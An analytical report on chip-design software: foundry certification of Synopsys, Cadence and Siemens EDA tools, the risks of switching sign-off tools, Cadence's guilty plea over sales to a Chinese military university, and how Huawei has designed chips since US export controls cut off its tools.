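The role of measured silicon in certification is less clear than the suppliers suggest. Siemens' *Solido and AI-powered EDA* (2026) says certification confirms that a tool's results match the behavior of real silicon, but then describes TSMC validating the simulator against its own physical models, which is a different test. The foundry makes test chips, measures their transistors and fits its models to the measurements. A simulator passes if it agrees closely enough with the models, so if a model is wrong, every certified simulator will be wrong in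 the same way. A rule checker only has to flag the violations defined in the foundry's design rule manual, which involves no measurement. Cadence's 2023 certification was for what the company called the latest N2 design rule manual.

Suppliers get direct feedback from silicon once a foundry has made enough chips. Synopsys (2026) reported in May that new sign-off features, developed with feedback from Samsung's 2-nanometer silicon, could make a design up to 2.7% faster while increasing leakage current by no more than 5%. A gain of that size matters to a customer choosing between tools, and a supplier without chips to measure would struggle to match it.

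Each approval covers one tool on one version of one process, so a vendor's coverage can be uneven. In Siemens's July 2026 list, Calibre is certified for rule checking on every listed generation of TSMC process, from 180 nanometers to A14. Aprisa is certified for 2 nanometers but has only early-access support for the latest 2-nanometer variant. Its A14 certification is in progress, and it has no entry for A16.

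Samsung runs its own approvals, so a supplier has to repeat the work with Samsung. Siemens (2025) announced certifications for Samsung processes from 14 nanometers to SF2 and SF2P, the first two versions of Samsung's 2-nanometer process. A year later, Cadence had tools certified for SF2P, according to Digital Engineering 24/7's *Cadence and Samsung Foundry Deepen Collaboration* (2026). Synopsys called its tools production-ready for the third version, and Siemens (2026) was working with Samsung to certify its software for the next generation of the process.

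Nearly all of this comes from press releases, which report passes but not failures. The foundries don't publish how large an error they allow, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are. But the frequent renewals can cause problems for a customer under an export order, even while its license key still works. A new version of the kit may need features that the customer's installed software lacks, and the foundry won't have approved using the two together.

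### Why sign-off tools are the hardest to replace

Kundojjala and colleagues attribute customers' loyalty largely to the work a team must repeat when it changes a tool, and write that "the flow itself is the lock-in." That work explains only part of the loyalty.

| Tool replaced | What the team has to repeat | What would catch a mistake by the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Equivalence check, place and route, all of sign-off | The equivalence checker, then sign-off |
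| Place and route | Extraction, timing, power and physical verification | Sign-off |
| Timing sign-off | Timing analysis, plus any layout changes it calls for | The finished chip |
| Physical verification | Rule checking and layout comparison, plus any fixes | Perhaps the foundry's own check, otherwise the finished chip |

The risk from a tool's mistakes, shown in the table's last column, explains the difficulty of changing tools better than repeated work does. PrimeTime and Calibre dominate timing sign-off and physical verification, even though so little comes after those steps that a change would require the least repeated work. If a place-and-route tool makes a mistake, sign-off will probably catch it, and the team loses days or weeks. If the sign-off tool misses a violation, the team may find out only after paying for masks and waiting months for the chips.

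Even without a bug, two good timing tools can disagree about the delay of the slowest path by perhaps a percent or two of the clock cycle. If the new tool underestimates the delay, the chip won't reach its intended speed. If it overestimates the delay, engineers will add stronger gates than the chip needs, and the chip will use more power. A company that has signed off ten chips with PrimeTime and measured them afterwards knows roughly how much safety margin to add to PrimeTime's results. It has no such record for Cadence's Tempus, even though TSMC has certified Tempus for N2. The company can build one by running both tools on the same designs for a few years, but it has to pay for both in the meantime.

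Calibre has a further advantage in its standing with the foundries, although TSMC also accepts other checkers. TSMC's certification program includes rule-checking software from all three suppliers, Cadence says that its Pegasus checker is certified for N2 and A16, and Europractice lists three supported checkers for every TSMC process from 28 to 7 nanometers. Kundojjala and colleagues say that foundries effectively mandate particular sign-off software, which is too strong for TSMC if it means that only Calibre is accepted.

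Calibre's main advantage is probably that most customers and the foundry's own engineers rely on it as the reference. When two checkers disagree about a layout, a customer will feel safer trusting Calibre's result. Calibre may also be ready sooner. It had its A14 certification in April 2026, when Cadence was still reporting work in progress, although Cadence didn't say which of its tools had yet to pass.

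### Weighing a cheaper tool against a failed chip

Suppose a rival supplier's sign-off tool would save a company $5 million on a project where redoing a failed chip would cost $50–100 million. Switching would lose money on average if it raised the probability of failure by more than the saving divided by the cost of redoing the chip. That threshold is 10 percentage points if the redo costs $50 million and 5 points if it costs $100 million.

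A failed chip also arrives late. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that launching a $200 million product six months earlier is worth more than $100 million. Adding $100 million for lost time raises the cost of failure to $175 million and lowers the break-even point to 2.9 percentage points. For an AI processor that would have earned $1 billion in those months, the break-even point is about half a percentage point. The $5 million saving is an assumption, but it would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion for a product like that.

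One objection is that most chips need a second attempt anyway. In a 2024 survey by Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group, only 14% of projects had chips that worked the first time, down from 24% in the previous survey, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The company might therefore fix a fault caused by the new tool in a round of corrections it was already going to pay for. If only 14% of chips would otherwise have succeeded the first time, and one extra round fixes everything, the new tool would have to cause faults in about 20% of projects to raise the overall risk of failure by 2.9 points.

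This objection has some force, but I doubt it would reassure many design managers. The survey covers all kinds of chips and all causes of failure, and companies facing a $75 million bill are presumably more careful than average. Corrections also differ in cost. A logic error may mean changing only a few wiring layers, while a timing problem throughout the chip could require a full set of new masks.

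A newcomer's harder problem is proving that its tool is safe. To be 95% confident that the tool adds less than 2.9 percentage points of risk, a cautious customer would want to see about 103 chips in a row without a failure caused by the tool. TSMC's customers had finished or were developing only about 95 designs for 2-nanometer chips in 2026, so even if every one had used the new tool successfully, the record would be slightly too short. Customers can also learn from older processes, test chips and side-by-side runs. But the small number of designs helps explain why they value a foundry's certification so much, since it substitutes for a track record that a new supplier can't build quickly.

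### Whether a team could manage without the three suppliers

A factory could make masks from a finished layout whatever software had produced it, so the common claim that nobody can design a leading-edge chip without Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA is literally false. In practice, a design team needs a layout that the foundry would accept and that would probably work, and whether it could produce one depends on how many of the three suppliers it has lost.

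- Without Siemens EDA, the team could check its layout with Pegasus. It would lose the usual reference for settling disputes, so the work would be slower and somewhat riskier.
- Without Cadence, it could use Synopsys's digital and analog tools, which Synopsys (2025) said were certified for N2P and A16. Analog engineers would have to leave Virtuoso, which could slow them down badly.
- Without Synopsys, it could use Cadence's certified tools for layout, extraction, timing and power, and Cadence's Genus for synthesis. It would have to rebuild its timing margins and replace any IP blocks it licensed from Synopsys.
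- With Siemens EDA alone, it would have excellent checking tools, but no certified place-and-route tool for A16 on Siemens's July 2026 list.
- Without any of the three, it would have no certified tools for most of the steps.

Designing a 2-nanometer chip without tools from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA is close to impossible, at least at TSMC. TSMC named 13 software partners in April 2026, but its certification tables for the newest processes list only these three. The 2024 tables also listed Ansys, which Synopsys has since bought. Other partners supply useful tools for particular jobs, and a determined team could write some of the missing software itself. But TSMC would still have to supply the data, support the formats and approve the results, and it has little reason to do that for one customer.

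Customers do move between the established suppliers. The best evidence is the place-and-route business that Cadence took from Synopsys after 2015. When Cadence launched its new tool, it promised chips that were 10–20% better on speed, power and area, so customers had more to gain than a lower software bill. They could also keep their old sign-off tools to check the new tool's work. More recently, a large cloud company used Cadence's full set of digital tools for the first AI chip whose layout it managed itself, according to Kundojjala and colleagues.

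Mixing suppliers also seems to be common. Synopsys said in 2023 that about two-thirds of 3-nanometer designs used only its tools, so about a third did not. If Siemens' Calibre has a share of over 85%, some of those two-thirds must have used it too, so Synopsys was probably not counting physical verification.

This is of limited help to a customer that loses all three suppliers at once. Cadence was an established company with foundry support, yet it took five years to win 10 to 15 percentage points of that market. A Chinese company under a broad export order would have to switch to tools with less foundry support, and it would not have the old sign-off tools to catch mistakes.

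Such a company might be designing for SMIC, China's largest foundry, in which case it would need tools approved by SMIC rather than TSMC. It is hard for outsiders to tell which tools SMIC's kits support, because SMIC has said very little in public about its most advanced processes. If a kit has rule-checking decks only for American tools, a Chinese place-and-route tool won't be enough, because the team will still need a working copy of Calibre or one of its American rivals to check the layout. SMIC could remove that obstacle without the US government's permission by writing decks for a Chinese checker and testing the results on its own chips, though it would have to repeat much of the work for each new process. Some Chinese tools have already won foundry approvals.

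## Cadence's illegal sales to a Chinese military university

Restrictions on selling design software work only if the suppliers comply. Between September 2015 and September 2020, Cadence sold or lent $45.3 million worth of tools to a Chinese military university that the US government had put on the Entity List. Cadence agreed to plead guilty in July 2025, less than four weeks after the government lifted its much broader restrictions on sales to China.

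### What Cadence supplied

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in the Chinese city of Changsha, answers to the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces. The United States put NUDT on the Entity List on February 18, 2015, for using American chips in its TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believed were helping to simulate nuclear explosions. From that day Cadence needed an export license to sell NUDT anything that US export rules covered, but it never got one.

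In Cadence's records the customer was Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which had been buying its tools since 2002. The address on file was 54 Beiya Road, Changsha. No such address exists, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, but 54 Deya Road is on the NUDT campus. BIS counted 56 illegal transactions with CSCC:

| What Cadence supplied | Transactions | Value |
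|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million |
| Hardware, lent | 22 | $9.9 million |
| IP blocks | 7 | $10.8 million |
| Software | 17 | $2.6 million |

Hardware made up 70% of the value, and software less than 6%. The hardware was probably mostly emulators, since one 2018 contract was for a "hardware simulation accelerator". The total is somewhat more than Cadence earned from the sales, because the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, the document that sets out the criminal charge, includes the market value of the loaned machines and of some goods for which Cadence recorded no revenue.

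An ordinary Chinese company could have bought the same products without an export license, because they fell under the lightly controlled codes 3B991, 3D991 and 3E991, or under no specific code. The sales were illegal only because of who the customer was, so the control depended on Cadence knowing the customer's identity and acting on it.

### Who in the company knew

Until 2019 Cadence had a single export control officer. On the day NUDT was added to the Entity List, the officer emailed colleagues that sales to the university would now need export licenses. The officer also trained the sales staff in China, and at least one session covered the duty to report customers with military ties or addresses at prohibited sites.

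Some of those staff instead hid CSCC's connection to NUDT, as Cadence admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025). In May 2015 the head of sales in China warned colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 the salesperson on the account told an NUDT professor that future projects could go ahead under the CSCC name or any other. In October 2019 a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email that linked CSCC to the People's Liberation Army and resend it without the reference.

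Information about the customer also reached senior executives. In March 2016 a regional sales director gave a presentation listing NUDT among four supercomputer centers under American "embargo". The corporate vice president for Asia Pacific sales took part in that meeting. BIS quotes a vice president for the same region, apparently the same person, who described himself as a good friend of CSCC's chief executive. In June 2017 he told a senior vice president that CSCC was the design arm of the maker of TianHe, then the world's second-fastest supercomputer. The senior vice president, whose reply began "Cool", wanted to sign CSCC up.

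That exchange doesn't prove that the senior vice president knew CSCC was NUDT. But the TianHe computers were the published reason for putting NUDT on the Entity List, so anyone who looked up the computer's name would have found the link to NUDT.

Other departments had pieces of the evidence:

- Service technicians went to the campus to install and repair the machines. One called it a "military based campus", and another explained that the site had no email or internet access.
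- Sales staff arranged training abroad for CSCC's engineers. The invitation letters for a course in Israel in 2016 stated that NUDT would pay the expenses.
- The credit department had reviewed CSCC since 2011 without ever seeing its accounts. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about the company in English, and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A finance vice president suggested relying on its payment history. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of goods to CSCC in about five months, a third of the total for the whole five years.

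Prosecutors stressed that employees in China had concealed the customer's identity from compliance staff, while BIS stressed how many people had reason to suspect it. The two accounts are compatible, but BIS's is more worrying for export control. Concealment by a few salespeople can't explain why nobody acted on NUDT email addresses in Cadence's support database, or on delivery addresses that didn't match the purchase orders.

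Commissions explain the salesperson's behavior better than the managers'. In 2020, commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of the salesperson's pay, but only 0.5% to 1.4% of pay for the three managers above. The managers probably cared more about keeping a large customer. In an August 2016 email, the Asia Pacific vice president complained that Cadence was losing business to competitors because it had stopped shipping hardware to CSCC over a late payment. Cadence made more than $43 million of the sales after that email.

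Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive of Intel in March 2025, previously ran Cadence for more than a decade (Free Malaysia Today, *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales*, 2025). The plea agreement and the BIS order identify employees by number or job title, and neither mentions Tan.

### How the sales came to light

In 2020 BIS tightened its rules on sales to military users in China, which were separate from the rules Cadence had broken. In response, Cadence's compliance staff reviewed their Chinese customers. They found no public record that CSCC existed. They also found the NUDT email addresses and the hardware on the NUDT campus, evidence that had been in the company's files for years. Cadence stopped dealing with CSCC on September 10, 2020.

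Cadence did not report what it had found. Instead, it agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that supplied processors for the TianHe computers. Phytium wasn't yet on the Entity List. Cadence checked that Phytium was a separate legal entity, obtained addresses unconnected with NUDT, and had Phytium sign a promise not to give listed parties access to the tools.

These checks showed that Phytium, apparently unlike CSCC, was a real company, but not that the tools would have new users. CSCC's head had told a Cadence executive in early October that CSCC "is effectively" Phytium. The account's salesperson named the same NUDT professor as the contact for both. A deputy general counsel wrote that the two were related, and asked whether a dispute over the loaned machines might affect revenue from a new hardware deal.

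Between November 2020 and February 2021, Cadence transferred the software and IP to Phytium, which paid nothing for the contracts. US rules forbid transferring or servicing an item that one knows was exported illegally, so this was a further violation even though Phytium was not yet on the Entity List. BIS sent Cadence a subpoena in February 2021, for reasons not given in the published documents. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on March 31, before it had transferred any hardware, and BIS added Phytium to the Entity List eight days later.

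CSCC itself was not added to the Entity List until June 2022, more than seven years after NUDT. CSCC's head complained in his October 2020 message that other American companies were still selling to it. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but a supplier that checked the list only for CSCC's name would have found no reason to refuse a sale at the time.

### How the penalties add up

Of the 61 charges BIS brought, 56 concerned transactions with CSCC, two concerned Phytium, and three concerned downloads by other listed companies. The Justice Department's press release, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, gives "at least 59" exports to CSCC, but the plea agreement and the charge both give 56.

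Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy to violate export controls. The headline penalties come to $213.1 million, but each agency gave Cadence credit for money it paid to the other:

| Penalty | Imposed | Credit | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS civil penalty | $95.3 million | $47.7 million | $47.7 million |
| Criminal fine | $72.5 million | $24.8 million | $47.7 million |
| Forfeiture of the proceeds | $45.3 million | none | $45.3 million |
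| Total | $213.1 million | $72.5 million | $140.6 million |

The credits equal the criminal fine to the cent. Cadence therefore paid the same total as if BIS had imposed its civil penalty and the Justice Department had taken the proceeds but imposed no fine. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Cadence's accounts, confirms that the company paid the $140.6 million during 2025.

The maximum criminal fine was twice the proceeds, or $90.6 million. Prosecutors took 20% off for cooperation and for improvements to Cadence's compliance program. Cadence got no credit for self-reporting because it hadn't disclosed the violations voluntarily. It got only partial credit for cooperation because it had failed to obtain some employees' messages or to arrange interviews with some of its staff in China.

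Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its announcement that strong penalties should deter other companies. A supplier that gains $45.3 million from illegal sales and pays $140.6 million if caught comes out ahead, on average, when the chance of getting caught is below 32%. The true threshold is lower because the $45.3 million is not all profit. If half of it were profit, the threshold would be 16%. But the guilty plea came almost ten years after the first illegal sale to a customer whose address was fictitious, and a cynical manager might well put the chance of getting caught below 16%.

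The calculation leaves out the possible loss of Cadence's right to export, which may be the larger threat. BIS made Cadence's export licenses and other export privileges conditional on its keeping to the settlement. The payment equaled about ten days' sales, based on Cadence's 2025 revenue of $5.3 billion, and losing the right to export would cost far more. Individuals could also still be charged over these sales, since the plea agreement protects only the company and its affiliates from further charges.

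The agreement puts Cadence on probation for three years and requires yearly reports to the Justice Department. Cadence must also carry out two internal audits for BIS, covering the years beginning in September 2025 and September 2026, with reports due in March 2027 and March 2028. Prosecutors decided the company did not need an outside monitor because it had hired more compliance staff and improved its screening. An internal audit should find a customer with a military email address, but it may be worse at finding one whose salesperson has learned to use a private address.

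### What a supplier can do to enforce a control

A supplier has several ways to keep its software from a prohibited user, and the Cadence case tested some of them.

Customer screening comes first, because every other method depends on knowing who the customer is. Checking names against the Entity List would not have flagged CSCC until 2022. Checking the customer's records against each other would have worked much better, as the 2020 review showed, though a careful front company could still evade this check by renting an office and using its own email domain. Screening is also harder when legality depends on how the customer plans to use the software. In December 2024, BIS clarified in the Federal Register (2024) that suppliers need an export license if they know a customer will use design software for an advanced chip to be made in China. Suppliers often have only the customer's word about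 the intended use.

Even after a customer downloads a program, the supplier can prevent its use by withholding the license key. A key is usually tied to a particular computer, typically a server that authorizes the engineers' machines to run the program, so a customer that copies the program to another site normally needs a new key to run it there. Between 2016 and 2021, gaps in Cadence's systems let Huawei, the Chinese foundry SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron download software after they were added to the Entity List. Each download was an illegal export, but the three companies never received keys for most of the programs. BIS didn't say how many of the programs they could use.

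License keys didn't stop NUDT, because Cadence's own staff emailed them to NUDT addresses. Tying a key to a machine also controls only which computer runs the program. The supplier can't tell from the key who is using that computer or whether it is in the building the customer named.

Cadence's software contracts generally run for two to three years, according to its *FY 2025 Form 10-K*, so a mistaken sale usually gives the customer the tools for no longer than that. If contracts last three years and start at random times, a third of customers will lose their tools within a year of an export order, and the average customer will have 18 months left. With two-year contracts, half will lose them within a year. A small portion of Cadence's software comes with a perpetual license, which would not expire after an export order.

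A supplier could once argue that renewing a license key was not a new export of controlled software, because the program had already been legally exported to China and the key was only a short file extending its use. BIS closed this possible gap in the same December 2024 rule. Any key, first or renewal, now falls under the same ECCN as the software it unlocks, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys*. A key that unlocks hardware is classified under the matching software ECCN, so a key for an emulator under 3B991 would presumably fall under 3D991. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* notes that the rule is in full effect.

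The clarification doesn't restrict any new products or customers. A Chinese company that can buy a program without an export license can also renew it without one. But once BIS restricts a program or a customer, the supplier needs an export license to renew existing copies too.

Withholding updates and support works even on perpetual licenses and unlicensed copies, though slowly. Cadence's perpetual licenses don't include new technology. Support may matter even more to a customer doing difficult work. A 2019 Cadence sales review of the CSCC account promised strong support for a 7-nanometer project, and the sales team had matched Cadence contacts with 15 key people at the customer. NUDT would have gotten none of this with an unlicensed copy. But withholding support can't stop engineers from using working features they already understand.

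Some design tools report where they are running to the supplier over the internet, which lets the supplier detect copies it never licensed. In 2017 Synopsys sued Ubiquiti Networks, an American maker of network equipment, alleging that it had used counterfeit keys. Cadence sued the Swedish engineering company Syntronic in 2021, relying on reports sent back by copies of its software. A California court ordered Syntronic to hand over computers from its Chinese office for inspection, despite the company's objection that Chinese privacy law forbade it.

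These cases show that a supplier can detect unlicensed use on the other side of the world and sometimes obtain the evidence, but not how much use goes undetected, because only detected users end up in court. Both defendants also had businesses in the United States that they stood to lose. A Chinese military laboratory has no such business, and if it has no internet connection, like the NUDT site, its copies of the software will never report anything to the supplier.

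Hosted access gives the supplier the most control. The software runs on computers that the supplier manages, and the customer logs in over the internet. The customer has no copy, and the supplier can end access the same day. Cadence offers many of its tools this way, including its emulators. A front company could still log in under a false name, but the supplier would see when and where it logged in from.

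Customers have good reasons to refuse hosted software, since they would have to put their unfinished designs on someone else's computers. A Chinese company would be giving an American supplier its secrets and the ability to cut off its access. Hosted services seem to be a small part of the business so far. Cadence includes them in its services revenue, which was 9% of the total in 2025 and also covers engineering work for customers. A US rule allowing only hosted access in China would make enforcement much easier, but it would probably also drive many customers to Chinese suppliers.

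### Whether software is harder to control than machines

Export controls on software are arguably weak because software is easy to copy. A chipmaking machine weighs tons, has to be shipped and installed, and can be in only one factory, while a program can cross a border in minutes and serve any number of users if they get around the license keys. NUDT's staff downloaded Cadence's software from the company's ordinary customer website.

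The Cadence case supports this reading less than it first appears to. Most of the value was in hardware that Cadence had to deliver, install and repair, and that hardware also reached the university, with Cadence's technicians present. The control failed because people at the supplier wanted the sale and nobody checked them, which could happen with any product. Physical goods do leave more evidence when a control has to work against the supplier's own staff, and the machines on the campus helped the compliance team identify the customer in 2020.

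On the other reading, stolen or expired software is a poor substitute for a current license, because it becomes less useful with each new manufacturing process and each new version of a foundry's design kit. A commercial chip designer with an unlicensed copy also risks lawsuits and can't ask the supplier for help when an expensive set of masks depends on the result.

How fast a copy loses value depends on what the user is making. At 28 nanometers the design rules have been stable for years, so a copy that works today will probably keep working as long as someone can keep an old computer running. Many military chips don't need anything newer. For a first design on a new process, though, an outdated copy may be almost useless. A Chinese foundry can slow the decline by still writing its design kits for the old versions its customers have, which may be part of how Huawei has managed with older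 tools.

The second reading is therefore more convincing for companies competing at the leading edge, which constantly need updates, foundry approval and support. A supplier can reliably withhold all three. The first is more convincing for military users with modest needs, who can use an old copy and have little to fear from a court in California. NUDT fell in between, as a military user with a 7-nanometer project. It went to some trouble to remain a paying customer of Cadence, presumably because it judged that an unlicensed copy would not be good enough.

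## Huawei after it lost access to US design tools

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, lost the right to buy American design software in May 2019. More than seven years later, its design arm, HiSilicon, still releases new phone processors, so the cut-off did not stop it from designing chips. The harm is harder to measure because Huawei also lost access to TSMC, which made its most advanced chips, about a year and a half later.

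### What the Entity List took away

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List, effective May 16, 2019. The affiliates listed in the National Law Review include Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, and two companies related to it, so Huawei could not keep buying through HiSilicon.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2019) explained that the export license requirement applied even to updates and bug fixes for software Huawei already had. HiSilicon could no longer get new software licenses or new versions of its tools. It also lost help from the suppliers' engineers, at least where that help involved sharing technical information covered by the rules.

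A temporary general license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) allowed some business with Huawei to continue, at first until August 19, 2019. It was meant for work such as maintaining phone networks that already ran on Huawei equipment, and it did not cover chip design.

CDRInfo's *Huawei Loses Access to Chip Design Updates from Synopsys* relayed a press report that Huawei could no longer get updates from Synopsys. It added that Mentor Graphics, now Siemens EDA, and China's Empyrean could not fully replace Synopsys and Cadence. Mentor was a doubtful alternative anyway, since the listing also covered its American software.

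Huawei kept the design programs already on its computers. Its contracts are not public, but if they ran for two to three years, as Cadence's generally do, its last fixed-term license keys would have expired by about May 2022. The programs it later downloaded through gaps in Cadence's systems may have been of little use without keys.

### How the 2020 rules cut off TSMC

For the first year, HiSilicon could still send its designs to TSMC. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei was the only customer for N7+, TSMC's first process to use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuit patterns. It was also among the first customers for the 5-nanometer process, N5, alongside Apple.

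In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended its rules to some goods foreign companies made with American technology. US export rules now covered chip designs produced with certain design software, even outside the United States. A foreign foundry also needed an export license to supply chips built to Huawei's designs if its factory, or a major part of it, was a product of certain American technology or software. TSMC's factories depended on American machines.

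Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed until August 2020, when BIS closed this route with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The rule also ended the temporary general license. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the new wording could cover a chip that another company had designed and made without Huawei's input, if the seller knew that Huawei was involved in the deal.

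The rule could also apply to a foreign chip because of the software used to design it. The export codes that could trigger the rule included 3D991, the lightly controlled code for the software that Cadence sold to the military university. If a chip was designed in Taiwan with such a program, selling it to Huawei could require an export license.

TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in late 2020. Huawei switched its flagship phones to processors from the American company Qualcomm, but export controls limited it to 4G versions.

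The 2020 rule formally applies to Chinese foundries that use American machines too, but SMIC has made phone processors for Huawei since 2023. SMIC may have had permission, though that seems unlikely. More probably, the threat of punishment deters TSMC, which has American customers to lose, much more than SMIC, which is already on the Entity List.

### The 14-nanometer claim

Pandaily's *Huawei Completes Localization of EDA Tools above 14nm* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, spoke about development tools at an internal meeting on February 28, 2023. Xu said that Huawei and its Chinese partners had "basically realised the goal" of building tools for chips as advanced as 14 nanometers, in TechCentral's translation, and would finish verifying them that year. Huawei confirmed the remarks to China Daily, but there is only the company's word that the tools were that good.

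"Above 14 nanometers" in some headlines means 14 nanometers and the older, larger nodes. Xu also said that Huawei had replaced 78 tools affected by export controls. TechNode (2023), citing the Chinese outlet Caixin, described these as software and hardware development tools, so Huawei was not claiming to have written 78 chip design programs.

Outside commentators mostly accepted the claim but questioned how much it mattered. Bloomberg's *Huawei Touts Progress Replacing Chip Design Software Led by US* noted that 14nm chips were a few generations behind the leading edge. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Develops Design Tools for 14nm Chips Amid US Ban* suggested that HiSilicon could start using the tools in 2023 or 2024, but questioned whether any foundry could make the resulting chips for it.

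It is also doubtful whether the tools of 2023 worked together, and even a program for every step is of little use if the programs can't read each other's files. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reports a November 2026 announcement that Huawei had linked software from several Chinese suppliers and tested the chain on a real chip project. He Qing, chairman of the Chinese supplier Phlexing, called this the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain. He was promoting a product, but the presentation took place at Huawei's own forum. If this description is right, the tools of 2023 did not yet form a connected set proven on a real chip, which makes the 2023 claim look weaker.

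Phlexing supplied two of the tools, both used at sign-off. GloryEX calculates the resistance and capacitance of a chip's wires, and GloryBolt checks whether power reaches every part of the chip. Huawei and Phlexing began developing a joint process design kit in 2024, according to 凤凰网's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026), a Chinese news report. The kit is meant to cover designs that combine different manufacturing processes and chip structures. Their joint work produced 27 new product features in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and they plan another 30 for 2027.

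These counts show sustained work but are little help in judging quality. Accounts of the event also omit the test chip's name, its node and whether it went into mass production. The announcement could equally describe tools that can finish a simple 28-nanometer chip or tools that can handle a new phone processor.

### What Huawei's chips show

The phone processors are better evidence than the announcements, because people outside Huawei have taken them apart.

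| Processor | Year | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000 | 2020 | TSMC N5, 5 nanometers |
| Kirin 9000s | 2023 | SMIC N+2, 7-nanometer class |
| Kirin 9030 | 2025 | SMIC N+3, an improved 7-nanometer-class process |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | Two stacked layers of logic |

The Kirin 9000s was the first of these that HiSilicon designed for SMIC. Making the first chips and building up stock for a phone launch takes months, so HiSilicon probably finished the design in 2022 or early 2023. Even a three-year license key issued just before the listing would have expired or been close to expiring by then, so it is unclear what software HiSilicon used.

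Huawei's new tools don't fully explain how HiSilicon designed the Kirin 9000s either. Xu claimed in February 2023 that they covered 14 nanometers and older nodes, but the Kirin 9000s was a 7-nanometer-class chip that must have been nearly finished by then. Unless Xu understated what the tools could do, HiSilicon needed others for at least part of the design. The simplest explanation is that it used older American tools, perhaps with in-house programs for what they couldn't do. HiSilicon could have used the American tools under perpetual licenses, under unusually long contracts or without valid licenses, but no public evidence shows which.

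HiSilicon and SMIC then improved on that chip, though both stayed well behind the leaders. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reported SemiAnalysis's measurements of the Kirin 9030. Its closest-spaced wires are 32.5 nanometers apart, tighter than on 18A, Intel's newest process, but its transistor density is 38% lower. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) also found that density had improved but a large gap in efficiency remained. Some of these differences could come from design software, since better tools produce chips that pack gates more tightly and waste less power. But SMIC's process would leave a gap even if HiSilicon had the best tools.

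Huawei responded by stacking circuits, using a method it calls LogicFolding. Engineers divide a circuit between two layers of silicon and bond the layers face to face, so a signal can go straight up to a nearby gate instead of a long way across the chip. The delay along a plain wire depends on its resistance times its capacitance. Both grow with length, so a wire half as long has about a quarter of the delay. The reduction is smaller on a real chip because designers already break up long wires with amplifying gates.

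Huawei reported that transistor density in the first such chip rose 54%, from 155 million to 238 million per square millimeter, and that top clock speed rose almost 13% (Silicon Semiconductor, *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era*, 2026). It launched the chip as the Kirin 9050 Pro on September 7 (Li and Ma, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, 2026). A teardown confirmed the stacked design (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*).

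A stacked processor is demanding for design software. Designers have to assign each gate to a layer, then check timing and heat across both layers. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, a 2026 paper by Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, reports that the chip has 50 million vertical connections, of which 10–15%, or 5 to 7.5 million, carry signals between the layers.

Yet in May 2026, less than four months before the launch, He Tingbo said that dividing logic freely between layers would need entirely new design tools, and that Huawei had only preliminary ones. Researchers at Peking University showed a prototype the same week, according to TrendForce's *Peking Univ. Unveils EDA for Huawei LogicFolding* (2026). The prototype came too late to have helped much with the Kirin 9050 Pro, unless Huawei had been using it privately. HiSilicon probably used existing tools and divided the circuit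 more simply, such as by assigning whole blocks to one layer or the other.

An analyst at the research firm TechInsights dismissed LogicFolding as advanced packaging under a new name. But TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (2026) also called the progress of China's design software companies the biggest unknown and said they could become a major disruptive force.

Huawei's AI chips are less useful as evidence on design tools, partly because it is less clear who made their silicon. The company featured the Ascend 910C at its 2025 conference, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and presented it again in May 2026 with the newer Ascend 950. It plans to bring LogicFolding to the Ascend 990 in about 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*.

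Huawei has kept designing chips, even if its own figures are generous. Huawei (2026) says it designed and mass-produced 381 chips in six years, or more than one a week, though many are presumably much simpler than a phone processor. It also says it has shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

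Huawei also says that its new phone chip has no American-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). That could be true even if the chip's designers used American software at every step.

### Separating the loss of tools from the loss of TSMC

Between May 2019 and late 2020, Huawei had lost its software suppliers but could still use its foundry. It released the Kirin 9000 on TSMC's newest process in that period, which suggests that a good design team can manage without updates and support for a year or so. It doesn't show much more than that, because suppliers prepare tools well ahead of production and HiSilicon probably had usable 5-nanometer tools before the listing.

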